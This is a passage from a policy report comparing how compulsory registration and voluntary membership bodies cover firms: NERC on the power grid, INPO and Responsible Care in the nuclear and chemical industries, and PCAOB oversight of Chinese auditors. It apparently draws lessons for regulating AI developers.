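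The direct duties apply only to firms that have registered. A firm that ignores the duty to register is breaking the law, but Rule 170.17 does not make it a member. Bylaw 1101 covers dealings with firms that should have registered but did not, which is why NFA could use it in the cases of the unregistered pool operators at Interactive Brokers and the unregistered firm that sent customers to TNT.

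## The electric grid: registration by law, and the disputes over who must register

On the American power grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private nonprofit, writes and enforces technical rules for power plants and high-voltage lines. NERC can put a company on its list of regulated firms without the company's consent, whereas the National Futures Association can cut off an unregistered adviser only if a member broker notices the adviser. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2009), which generates power at its dams, complained that NERC had "involuntarily registered" its Tulsa district in May 2007.

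NERC's power comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in August 2005. The section requires "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system to comply with reliability standards. That system includes the larger power plants and the high-voltage network, but not the local wires that serve streets and houses. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and must approve a standard before it becomes binding. The eCFR's *Jurisdiction and applicability* extends the duty to government bodies and leaves out only Alaska and Hawaii.

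### Why voluntary standards ended

Utilities founded NERC in 1968 and followed its standards voluntarily for decades. NERC could not fine a utility that ignored them. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. A software fault had disabled the alarms in FirstEnergy's control room. The failure spread from line to line and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

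In the example of the ten firms, a holdout hurt the others by taking their clients. On a shared grid the harm is physical, since a utility that skimps on tree trimming can black out the customers of companies that followed every rule. A core of willing members is therefore not enough to keep the grid reliable.

FERC certified NERC as the national enforcer in July 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect on June 18, 2007. They cover matters such as staff training, tree trimming and the equipment that isolates a damaged line. NERC delegated much of the daily enforcement to what were then eight regional bodies.

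### Registered without being a member

Membership of NERC is still voluntary, and members help choose the committee that elects its board. But registration is required by law, so a company that never joins must follow the same standards. It can escape them only by selling or closing its equipment, or by falling below a threshold. Registration also raises fewer free-association problems than compulsory membership, because it doesn't force anyone to join an organization.

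FERC has kept the two roles apart. In April 2007 it rejected a $6,000 membership fee proposed by the Southwest Power Pool, then one of the regional bodies. NERC does not depend on dues for its statutory work either. A plan that FERC approved in 2006 divides the cost according to electricity use. The regional bodies bill the companies that supply customers, so a power plant owner that dislikes a ruling has no dues to withhold.

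### How a company gets onto the registry

NERC's Rules of Procedure sort companies by what they do on the grid, and one company can belong to several categories. Each category brings its own set of standards. The main size and voltage thresholds in the early years were these:

| Category | What the company does | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Generator owner or operator | Owns or runs a power plant | One generating unit above 20 MVA, or a plant above 75 MVA in total, connected at 100 kV or more |
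| Transmission owner or operator | Owns or runs high-voltage lines and substations | An "integrated" part of the network at 100 kV or more |
| Distribution provider | Runs the wires between the high-voltage network and customers | Peak demand above 25 MW, directly connected to the bulk power system |
| Load-serving entity | Obtains power and transmission for its customers | Peak demand above 25 MW, directly connected to the bulk power system |

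A kilovolt (kV) is a thousand volts. Megavolt-amperes (MVA) measure a generator's size and are roughly comparable to megawatts (MW). Suppose a plant has five units of 18 MVA each, connected at 138 kV. Each unit is below the 20 MVA threshold, but together they total 90 MVA, so the owner must register. With four units, the total would be 72 MVA and the owner would not have to register.

Companies are supposed to register themselves, but NERC does not rely on them to do so. NERC and the regional bodies must find and register every company that meets the criteria, according to NERC's *Statement of Compliance Registry Criteria* (2012). ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for the mid-Atlantic and Great Lakes area, will register a qualifying company that fails to register itself, according to its *RF Organization Registration Procedure*.

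A regional body may also make exceptions to the thresholds. It may register a company that falls outside them if it can reasonably show that the company uses, owns or operates part of the bulk power system and is "material" to the system's reliability. It may also register a whole class of small companies whose combined effect is material. It may leave out a company that meets the criteria if it can show that the company has no material effect.

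A company that disputes its registration can appeal to NERC, then to FERC, and finally to a federal appeals court. Appeals have changed outcomes, including for three electricity retailers in the first year of mandatory standards.

### Retailers that owned no wires

Direct Energy, Sempra Energy Solutions and Strategic Energy sold electricity to customers over other companies' wires. They accepted registration as "purchasing-selling entities", a category for companies that buy and sell power. But ReliabilityFirst also registered them as load-serving entities, and NERC upheld this in August 2007. FERC's *Order on Electric Reliability Organization Registry Determinations* (2007) describes the dispute.

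NERC argued that the retailers acted as load-serving entities because they obtained power and transmission for their customers. Grid operators need demand forecasts, and NERC feared that nobody would be responsible for supplying them for the retailers' customers. It also argued that retailers as a class had a material effect because several states in the region had opened their markets to competition.

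The retailers replied that the threshold required a direct connection to the bulk power system, and that they owned no equipment to connect. They added that other companies already supplied the data, and that other regional bodies had declined to register retailers in this category. About 280 requirements applied to load-serving entities. NERC admitted that many did not suit a company without equipment. But it had not fully specified which ones the retailers had to follow, so they could be penalized for breaking a requirement without having been told it applied to them.

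Several large utilities, including Exelon, Duke Energy and FirstEnergy, sided with NERC. They had a commercial interest in the result. Consumers Energy, for example, said a utility should not have to pay for reserve power for customers it did not serve.

In December 2007 FERC reversed NERC's decision. It read the threshold as the retailers did, because NERC's reading made every customer in the country "directly connected", which left the phrase with no effect. It found that the claim about the retailers' combined effect had been asserted without evidence, and it saw no reason to treat them differently from retailers elsewhere. By then ReliabilityFirst had cut the list of relevant standards to eleven, but one of these did not apply to load-serving entities, and another already applied to the retailers as purchasing-selling entities.

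FERC still thought there might be a gap in the data. It gave NERC 75 days to submit a plan for closing it, and in March 2008 NERC published draft criteria with a new category for this purpose. The retailers had won under the existing criteria, but NERC could change those criteria with FERC's approval.

### A power plant beside a nuclear station

The next dispute was over whether a company already on NERC's registry had to be registered for additional roles. New Harquahala owned a 1,092 MW power plant in Arizona and was registered as a generator owner and operator. A 26-mile, 500 kV line carried its power to the Hassayampa substation. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional body for the western grid, registered the company as a transmission owner and operator too, and NERC agreed. The company appealed, and FERC ruled on the appeal in *Order Denying Appeal of Electric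 Reliability Organization Compliance Registry Determination* (2008).

New Harquahala argued that the line was not an "integrated" part of the network because it served only one plant and carried no other power. If the line failed, the company said, the only harm would be its own lost sales. In 2006, lightning caused a severe fault on the line on the day of highest demand in the area, without harming the wider grid. The company expected the training required of transmission operators to cost more than $1 million at first and about as much every year afterward. It also complained that few other plants with such lines had been registered.

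NERC pointed out that about 10,000 MW of generation connected at or near Hassayampa, including Palo Verde, the country's largest nuclear plant. When a short circuit occurs on a line, automatic switches at both ends must disconnect it within a fraction of a second. If they are slow, the voltage drops across the area and other plants shut down to avoid damage. In June 2004, a fault on a nearby line and a switch that failed to open had shut down about 5,000 MW of generation, including all three Palo Verde reactors. Yet no standard required anyone to coordinate the protective equipment on New Harquahala's line with its neighbors' equipment unless the company was registered for transmission.

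FERC upheld the registration in May 2008. It declined to decide what "integrated" meant and relied instead on the power to designate a company that is material to reliability. This was reasonable on the evidence, because the lightning strike had shown only that the protection worked once, and the danger was that it could fail another time.

The registration left open which transmission standards applied. Some made little sense for a power plant. For example, some would have required the company, as transmission operator, to give orders to itself as generator. FERC told NERC and the company to negotiate a list of applicable standards within 60 days. FERC staff were still dealing with NERC's filings on the matter in February 2011, nearly three years after the ruling.

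### Two wind farms and a weaker case

FERC had said it was not ruling on every private line, but in 2011 it applied the same reasoning to two smaller plants with longer lines. Cedar Creek, a 300 MW wind farm in Colorado, owned 72 miles of a 76-mile, 230 kV line. Milford, a 203.5 MW wind farm, had an 88-mile, 345 kV line, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011). WECC and NERC registered both companies as transmission owners and operators.

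Neither line ended at a hub like Hassayampa, a point both companies stressed. Cedar Creek said that the local utility could disconnect its line if anything went wrong. Both relied on engineering studies that found no harm to the grid from their connection. Milford asked why it should keep certified transmission operators on duty around the clock for switches it rarely used, when much larger plants that started and stopped more often did not have to. In 2009, a NERC working group had recommended against registering a plant operator as a transmission operator merely because of such a line. The group preferred to apply selected standards to the lines.

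FERC rejected the appeals in June 2011 and confirmed this in November, in its *Order Denying Rehearing and Partially Granting Clarification* (2011). Each company controlled equipment at its end of the line that had to be coordinated with the utility's equipment at the other end. The engineering studies had not tested what would happen if the two were badly coordinated or if someone operated a switch by mistake. Milford's equipment also had to operate as part of an automatic scheme that kept the surrounding network within safe limits.

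FERC had less evidence than in the Arizona case, where it could point to actual failures at the same substation. Here it relied mostly on what a failure might do. A trade group for power producers, the Electric Power Supply Association, objected that FERC could use the word "material" to register almost any company for any duty it wanted to impose. NERC had won the case, but it too asked FERC to clarify that the findings did not extend to all plants with private lines.

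The drawback of designation is that a company cannot tell in advance whether it will be covered. New Harquahala had complained that it might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on compliance while its status was uncertain.

The regional bodies later lost much of their discretion. The standards apply to equipment defined as part of the bulk electric system. Until 2012, that definition covered facilities "generally" at 100 kV or more and allowed regional differences. In *Revisions to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System*, FERC approved a fixed threshold of 100 kV, with listed inclusions and exclusions. A separate procedure can add or remove individual pieces of equipment.

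### Federal agencies: covered, but exempt from fines

Several of the government bodies that own dams, power lines and substations resisted registration. One was the Department of Energy office responsible for a uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The plant had once used about 2,000 MW, but had been on standby since 2001 and needed only about 45 MW. Its two large switchyards still carried about 450 MW for the neighboring utility, according to FERC's *Order on Appeal of Electric Reliability Organization Compliance Registry Determination* (2008).

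The department argued that it had leased the site to a private company, USEC, which ran and maintained the switchyards. It also submitted a 1976 study to show that the switchyards could not disrupt the grid. NERC answered that an owner can pass on its duties only through a written agreement in which the other party accepts them. The lease required USEC to keep the premises in good condition, but the part the department submitted did not mention reliability standards, and USEC had told ReliabilityFirst that there was no understanding that it would comply with them.

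FERC upheld the department's registration as a transmission owner, transmission operator and distribution provider, because otherwise neither the owner nor the tenant would have been responsible. It gave the study little weight, since the network and the plant's demand had changed greatly in 32 years. But it sent back a fourth registration, as a load-serving entity, because NERC had not shown that the department supplied power to any customers, and the department might have been only a large customer itself.

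The Army Corps of Engineers objected more broadly that NERC, a private body, had no authority over a federal agency. FERC ruled in its October 2009 *Order Addressing Applicability of Section 215 of the Federal Power Act* that federal agencies must comply. The Corps had little money at stake because NERC had set the Corps's penalty at zero.

In July 2011 NERC fined another agency, the Southwestern Power Administration, which sells hydroelectric power for the government, $19,500. The agency and the Department of Energy asked FERC to dismiss the fine, arguing that section 215 gave NERC no authority to fine a federal body. FERC upheld it in its *Order on Review of Notice of Penalty* (2012), reasoning that Congress had placed federal agencies under section 215 and had allowed fines on users, owners and operators.

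The agency took the case to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit and won in August 2014. The court agreed that FERC can enforce compliance by federal agencies. But the government can be made to pay fines only if a law says so unequivocally, and section 215 does not, according to the summary in Justia's *Southwestern Power Admin., et al. v. FERC* (2014). The fine was small, but the ruling applies to every federal agency on the registry, so these agencies have the same duties as private companies without the same financial reason to perform them.

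### Removing low-risk companies and adding solar farms

The disputes so far have been about how to read the criteria. NERC and FERC have also changed the criteria when they covered too much or too little.

In December 2014 NERC proposed "risk-based registration". FERC approved most of the proposal in March 2015 and, after asking for more evidence, agreed in October to remove the category of load-serving entities. The changes also abolished the category of purchasing-selling entities and raised the threshold for distribution providers from 25 MW to 75 MW. NERC argued, much as the retailers had in 2007, that other registered companies already did the work that mattered. Retailers without equipment no longer had to register in either of the disputed categories.

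The spread of wind, solar and battery plants created the opposite problem, because many of them did not have to register and each could seem too small to matter. These plants connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output into alternating current. The 20 MVA threshold had been written for single large machines, while a solar farm consists of many small units. In practice, such a farm had to register only if its total capacity exceeded 75 MVA and it connected at 100 kV or more.

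Inverter-based plants could, however, fail at the same moment. During a wildfire in southern California in August 2016, faults on high-voltage lines caused about 1,200 MW of solar generation to drop off the grid. Many of the inverters had measured a brief disturbance incorrectly and switched off. Similar events followed elsewhere. In November 2022 FERC ordered NERC to find and register the owners and operators of unregistered inverter-based plants that together have a material effect on the grid. Its timetable gave NERC until May 2026 to finish.

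NERC responded with a second category of generator owners and operators. It covers inverter-based plants outside the old definition that have a capacity of at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kV or more, under the criteria that NERC submitted to FERC. The following invented plants show the difference:

| Solar plant | Under the old thresholds | Under the new category |
|---|---|---|
| 70 MVA, connected at 138 kV | Outside, because it is below 75 MVA | Covered |
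| 40 MVA, connected at 69 kV | Outside on both size and voltage | Covered |
| 15 MVA, connected at 69 kV | Outside | Outside |
| Two neighboring plants of 12 MVA each, with separate owners and a shared connection at 69 kV | Outside | Both covered, because they total 24 MVA |

The criteria in the last row cover a plant that "contributes" to a total of 20 MVA through a shared connection, so developers cannot avoid registration by dividing one large site among several companies. A threshold based on the computing used to train an AI model would need a similar rule against splitting.

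A lower threshold settles the registration question for thousands of megawatts at once. If FERC had kept the old thresholds and relied on designation, as it had with the wind farms, NERC would have had to prove a material effect for each small plant or for a class of them, and it had failed to prove one for a class in the retailers' case. The burden of the lower threshold falls on small operators, some of which have never had to keep compliance records.

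### Data centers as users of the grid

The next gap is very large consumers of electricity. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centers using about 1,500 MW to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously and switch to backup power. Their equipment had reacted to brief dips in voltage as its owners intended, but the grid suddenly had far more power than it needed. An unexpected loss of demand can destabilize a grid just as a loss of generation can.

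Section 215 covers "users" of the bulk power system, which gives NERC and FERC a strong argument that it covers a data center supplied directly from high-voltage lines. But the registry has had no category for a company that only consumes power. FERC had doubts about the uranium plant in 2008 because a load-serving entity had to serve somebody other than itself, and the registry no longer has that category. A data center that owns a high-voltage substation might qualify as a transmission owner, as the uranium plant did. But the plant's switchyards also carried power for other customers, and a line that carries power to only one site usually falls outside the definition.

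Proposals to register very large loads would fill this gap by making the companies that run them directly responsible for how their equipment behaves during a disturbance. These companies might have to share forecasts and technical models of their demand, keep their equipment connected through brief dips in voltage, and warn grid operators before large changes in demand. Registration would concern a data center's effect on the grid and would give NERC no authority over the AI models trained there.

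The alternative is to leave the task to utilities, which can write such conditions into their contracts to connect data centers. This avoids creating a new class of registered companies, and the utility already knows the site. But the conditions would vary between utilities, and a utility competing for a large customer may hesitate to insist on costly ones. NERC would also be able to penalize only the utility for a breach, even if the customer owned the equipment.

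If NERC registers large loads, the earlier disputes suggest where the companies will object. A per-site threshold would miss groups of smaller data centers that react to the same fault in the same way, as small solar farms did. Standards written for utilities would include duties that a data center cannot perform, which is what the retailers and New Harquahala complained about. One company may also own the building while another owns the computers and a third runs the backup power. Under the rule FERC applied to the uranium plant, a registered owner would remain responsible unless another company had accepted the owner's duties in writing.

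## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: membership without a legal duty

Congress made the power grid's standards mandatory after a blackout, but no law ever required firms to join the safety programs that the nuclear and chemical industries set up after disasters. Nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Chemical makers created Responsible Care after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

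Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). By contrast, King and Lenox found that 160 of about 1,500 American chemical firms, or 11%, belonged to Responsible Care in 1996.

### Why every nuclear utility belongs to INPO

INPO inspects its members' plants, rates them and spreads good practice among them. Its founders assumed that one serious accident could ruin every nuclear company. INPO's *Member Services* web page for prospective members still describes an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". The scholar Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. But a shared reputation also gives each company a reason to free-ride, so it cannot explain full membership without some further pressure.

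Part of that pressure comes from insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, a type that the industry set up itself, according to World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. Its policyholders share one another's losses, so they have a financial interest in how well each plant is run. In 1984, as a condition of insurance, NEIL required the utility Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors. The condition did not require INPO membership, but a utility that left INPO would soon have had no new evaluations to share. INPO's practices also help insurers decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, according to Camacho.

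Utilities also put pressure on one another. INPO reports its findings to a utility's chief executive in person, and executives from other utilities sometimes join its inspectors, so a manager who dismisses the findings may do so in front of peers.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO. It can order a plant to close, and it would still regulate a utility that resigned from INPO. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO showed the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one of them, the NRC then inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC also relies on INPO for some of its work on training. The two bodies are therefore less separate than INPO's voluntary status suggests.

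### Peach Bottom: a member that resisted

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO's criticism for about three years without leaving INPO. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board on January 11, 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they put it in category 5, INPO's lowest, and Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the following meeting that Pate sent Everett a special letter about it. Pate met Everett privately in April 1986, and the NRC's chairman did the same in November. After an inspection that autumn, INPO raised the plant by one category.

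On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. General Electric engineers reported the sleeping to the NRC after failing to get management to act. The company running the plant had hired them in late 1986 to make its operators more professional.

Everett then asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of five advisers from the industry. But the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. The company blamed the plant, while INPO blamed the company's head office. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives "the strongest tongue-lashing" his spokesman had ever heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO returned the plant to its lowest category the same month. When inspectors reported more problems in October, Everett asked, in effect,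 why they were telling him this when he had just reorganized the company.

In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation of the sleeping. It handed over the file after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. The file contained seven inches of interview records. Witnesses described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

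In his letter, Pate called for new senior managers from outside the company. He also asked Everett to send copies to the plant's co-owners, which all belonged to INPO, and to NEIL and the NRC's leaders. INPO could not close the plant itself, but it could show its evidence to the companies and officials with power over Philadelphia Electric.

The company replied 18 days later. It maintained that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but its management accepted full responsibility. The company had already hired 29 people from outside and was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear work. Everett was still chief executive in February 1988, when he signed Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette had replaced him by August. The plant had still not restarted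 in October, when the NRC published its review of the plan.

Philadelphia Electric stayed in INPO throughout and asked it for help, which suggests that leaving was not a practical way to escape criticism. But INPO's private warnings had failed for more than two years before the shutdown. The company's leadership changed while it needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it is hard to say how much Pate's letter contributed to the change. A voluntary body without such a regulator behind it would have had less influence over the company.

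### Responsible Care: a duty that ends with membership

Responsible Care is a program of the main American chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council. Members ratified it in October 1989. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

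The original program had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt them, including firms that had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. But a firm could end this duty by resigning from the association, and still make and sell chemicals.

Antitrust law kept member chemical makers from jointly boycotting a former member, as Lenox notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003). They therefore had no equivalent of the futures industry's ban on dealing with non-members, which operates under a federal regulator.

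The program's coverage depends heavily on how it is measured. Members made up 11% of the firms that King and Lenox studied in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. In the late 1990s, the whole association's roughly 180 members produced more than half of the industry's output by volume. Output is a reasonable measure if pollution rises with production. It is a weaker measure of disaster risk, because an accident at a small firm's plant could also damage the whole industry's reputation.

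### Which chemical makers joined

King and Lenox tested whether dirtier firms were more likely to join. A firm with a poor record might join for protection, since after an accident it could claim to have followed accepted practice. Economists call it adverse selection when a program attracts the firms that most need its good reputation, including some that do not deserve it.

The study used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. It covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and counted emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity using the reporting limits in federal rules on accidental spills. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit.

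Large plants usually emit more, so King and Lenox estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and line of business in each year. They scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level, then averaged the scores for each firm, giving larger plants more weight. Suppose a firm makes three quarters of its output at a plant that scores 0.6 and the rest at one that scores −0.2. The firm's score is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it pollutes more than its peers.

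This score compares a firm only with others in the same business. Making some chemicals releases far more toxic material than making others, so King and Lenox also measured how dirty each business was. They recorded each firm's size, its focus on chemicals and how well people knew it, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognized the company or its brands. On average, fewer than 4% of the students recognized a given firm.

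A statistical model then estimated how each trait affected the chance that a firm belonged to the program in 1990. Firms were more likely to belong if they were larger, better known or more focused on chemicals. They were also more likely to belong if they polluted more than their peers or worked in dirtier lines of business. All of these effects were statistically significant.

This table gives approximate probabilities calculated from the published coefficients. The first firm has average values for 1990 to 1996 on every measure. Each of the others differs from it on one measure, by one standard deviation.

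| Firm | Approximate chance of belonging in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average on every measure | 3.2% |
| Better known | 4.6% |
| More focused on chemicals | 4.8% |
| Pollutes more than its peers | 4.9% |
| Larger, with about eight times as many employees | 8.9% |
| Works in dirtier lines of business | 9.2% |

Dirtier firms joined more often, but a firm's size and line of business mattered more than whether it was dirtier than similar firms. A large company making hazardous chemicals has good reasons to join even if it runs its plants well.

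The finding also depends on how firms reported their emissions. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully than outsiders, which would make members look dirtier. Members may also have needed fewer workers for the same output. The study measured a plant's size by its workforce, so this would make their emissions look too high for their size.

Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programs in a 2003 paper on adverse selection. Lenox says the chemical industry's free riders were mostly small firms, or firms that made few chemicals, and suspects that their absence did not worry outsiders much.

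### Departures and the certification rule

In the example of the ten firms, each departure made the next more likely. Responsible Care did not unravel in this way in its early years. The number of members in the study rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Some firms left, but like the members, they were larger and dirtier than firms outside the program. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones, or that dirty firms were rushing to join.

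Firms outside the program may also have felt some pressure. After 1990 their yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned the attention of activists and others toward non-members. If so, firms that avoided the program's duties by staying out still faced public scrutiny. They did not test this explanation directly, and non-members may have improved for other reasons.

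The association later made the program more demanding. In 2002, it responded to Lenox's criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A 2005 rule requires members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, contrasts the program's mandatory audits with other industries' voluntary measures.

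Certification changed what members had to do but gave the association no power over other firms. It could have reduced coverage by giving reluctant members a reason to resign. In the example of the ten firms, a typical member would resign if certification cost more than $350,000 a year and brought no benefit. But certification can also make membership worth more, because customers and insurers have better reason to trust an audited firm. A stricter rule can shrink or strengthen a voluntary body, depending on how much outsiders value the certificate.

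### Why one body reached everyone

According to King and Lenox, Rees's explanation starts with the nuclear industry having far fewer companies than the chemical industry. In a small group, each company can see who is missing, and even one absence matters. Among 1,500 chemical firms, most of them unknown to the public, a small holdout attracts little notice.

Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear utilities. In the example of the ten firms, the holdout profited by cutting its price and taking the members' clients. A utility with a protected territory could not do this, but chemical makers could, and so could developers outside the voluntary AI bodies proposed in 2026. Limited competition cannot fully explain INPO's complete membership, however, because many states have since opened their electricity markets and every utility with a nuclear plant still belongs.

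Licensing may also explain why nuclear utilities stay in INPO. A utility cannot run a reactor without the NRC's permission, and it may expect more attention from the NRC if it leaves INPO, which the NRC relies on. Responsible Care had no comparable regulator behind it. The insurance explanation would hold even if the NRC ignored INPO, because a utility needs to satisfy NEIL, and NEIL wants INPO's evaluations.

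Visible accidents alone do not explain why the nuclear industry achieved full membership and the chemical industry did not. Three Mile Island harmed the whole nuclear industry, but Bhopal also harmed the whole chemical industry, and investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies. Both industries therefore had a shared reputation to protect. The visibility of individual firms may still matter, because a company that runs a reactor is hard to overlook. King and Lenox give General Electric as an example of a diversified company that can make chemicals without the public thinking of it as a chemical maker.

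The two industries differed in all of these conditions, so comparing them cannot separate the conditions' effects. The comparison does show that a body can sign up every firm in an industry without a legal duty to join, and that fear of a competitor's accident is not enough to make every firm join. New reactor companies offer some further evidence because they share only some of the utilities' conditions.

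### Reactor startups that have not joined

A restarted plant is simpler to cover if its owner already runs other reactors, because the owner is already an INPO member. Many reactor startups, however, have never built a plant. INPO has a separate program for reactor suppliers, which had 11 participants in April 2026, including Westinghouse, TerraPower and NuScale. Another seven companies had signed confidentiality agreements with INPO, and five more were in early talks.

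The gap was widest in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors, which aimed to have reactors running by July 4, 2026. Only one of its nine companies, Natura Resources, was in INPO's supplier program. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy did not rule out joining. The others either did not reply to Camacho or did not say whether they would join.

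They hesitate partly because of the cost. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that new companies question any expense that does not directly add to their profits, and that they have not seen INPO's benefits for themselves. INPO argues that safer operation saves money, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, but this is less persuasive to companies that have no reactor.

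Some startups also doubt that INPO's methods, which it developed around large conventional reactors, fit their technology. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit to those methods before the NRC had settled its own oversight of very small commercial reactors. INPO has invited newcomers onto an advisory committee so that they can influence its approach. Startups that plan to own their plants will also need operator training, which utilities have traditionally handled themselves, and INPO can offer it.

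The companies outside INPO's supplier program may still join later. Many have only designs so far, and a supplier faces a different decision from a utility with a working plant. Meanwhile, the NRC is planning fewer inspections at power plants, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the change partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That defense is weaker for a company that INPO does not inspect.

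Insurance may matter more as these companies start to build. If most of them join INPO when they first need to insure a working reactor, that would be evidence that INPO has full membership because of insurers, rather than because there are few utilities. If they can get insurance on good terms without joining, INPO could end up covering only the older plants.

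## Foreign auditors: access to American stock markets as the lever

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. If the company operates in China, its auditor usually works there too, and American inspectors cannot enter the auditor's office or read its files without China's consent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects these auditors, gained full access to Chinese audit firms only in 2022, after Congress threatened to bar their clients from American stock markets.

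The PCAOB is a statutory overseer, not an SRO. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom discredited the accounting profession's self-regulation. Audit firms must register with the PCAOB, but they are not members and have no vote in it. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers. The SEC (2026) approved a fee of $306 million for 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million.

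An SRO would face the same obstacle abroad that the PCAOB faced in China. Even if a firm is willing to obey an American enforcer, its own government may forbid it to.

### How the duty to register reaches abroad

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign public accounting firms* (2020), a foreign firm that prepares such an audit is bound "in the same manner and to the same extent" as an American one. It must follow the PCAOB's standards, accept inspections and produce documents. Congress made some allowance for foreign law by letting the PCAOB accept documents through a foreign regulator.

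The duty to register also covers a firm that does a large part of an audit signed by another firm. The main test in the PCAOB's rules is whether the firm accounts for at least 20% of the audit's hours or fees, or audits a unit with at least 20% of the client's assets or revenue. Suppose an American firm signs the audit of a company with a factory in China, and a Chinese firm does 300 of the 1,000 hours of work. The Chinese firm must register. If it did only 150 hours, on a factory with a tenth of the company's assets and revenue, it could stay unregistered, but the American firm would have to supervise its work. In December 2025 the PCAOB, like the National Futures Association, acted against the firm it could reach, sanctioning an American firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm based in China.

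### Registered, but closed to inspectors

Dozens of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong registered, but the Chinese authorities would not let the PCAOB inspect them fully. One reason they gave was the law on state secrets, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). The audit file of a state oil company, for example, may hold details of its reserves and contracts. An auditor could be breaking Chinese law if it gave such a file to American inspectors, but withholding it violated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

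Negotiations went on for years. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for particular investigations, but did not let it inspect the firms regularly. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers, and in 2015 four of them settled for $500,000 each.

Chinese officials insisted on reviewing audit papers before the PCAOB saw them, and on giving access only under a cooperative agreement. The PCAOB answered that other countries had similar legal requirements and that it had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities (Flook, 2021, *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*). With China, either the talks failed or the authorities did not do what they had agreed to.

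Despite the refusal, the auditors stayed registered during these years, and their clients kept raising money from American investors. Allowing this became harder to defend in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales.

### The delisting threat

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which put the main penalty on the auditors' clients. When the PCAOB determines that a foreign authority's position prevents it from completely inspecting or investigating the audit firms in a jurisdiction, the SEC identifies every listed company that used one of those firms for its annual report. An identified company must disclose any ties to a foreign government. If the SEC identifies a company three years in a row, it must ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over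 the counter.

Neither the companies nor the SEC can do much to stop this process once the PCAOB has made its determination. A company has 15 business days to show that the SEC identified it by mistake, but the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* page says this is "not a forum to debate" the PCAOB's findings. The ban is mandatory, so the SEC cannot waive it to spare a popular company or as a diplomatic favor.

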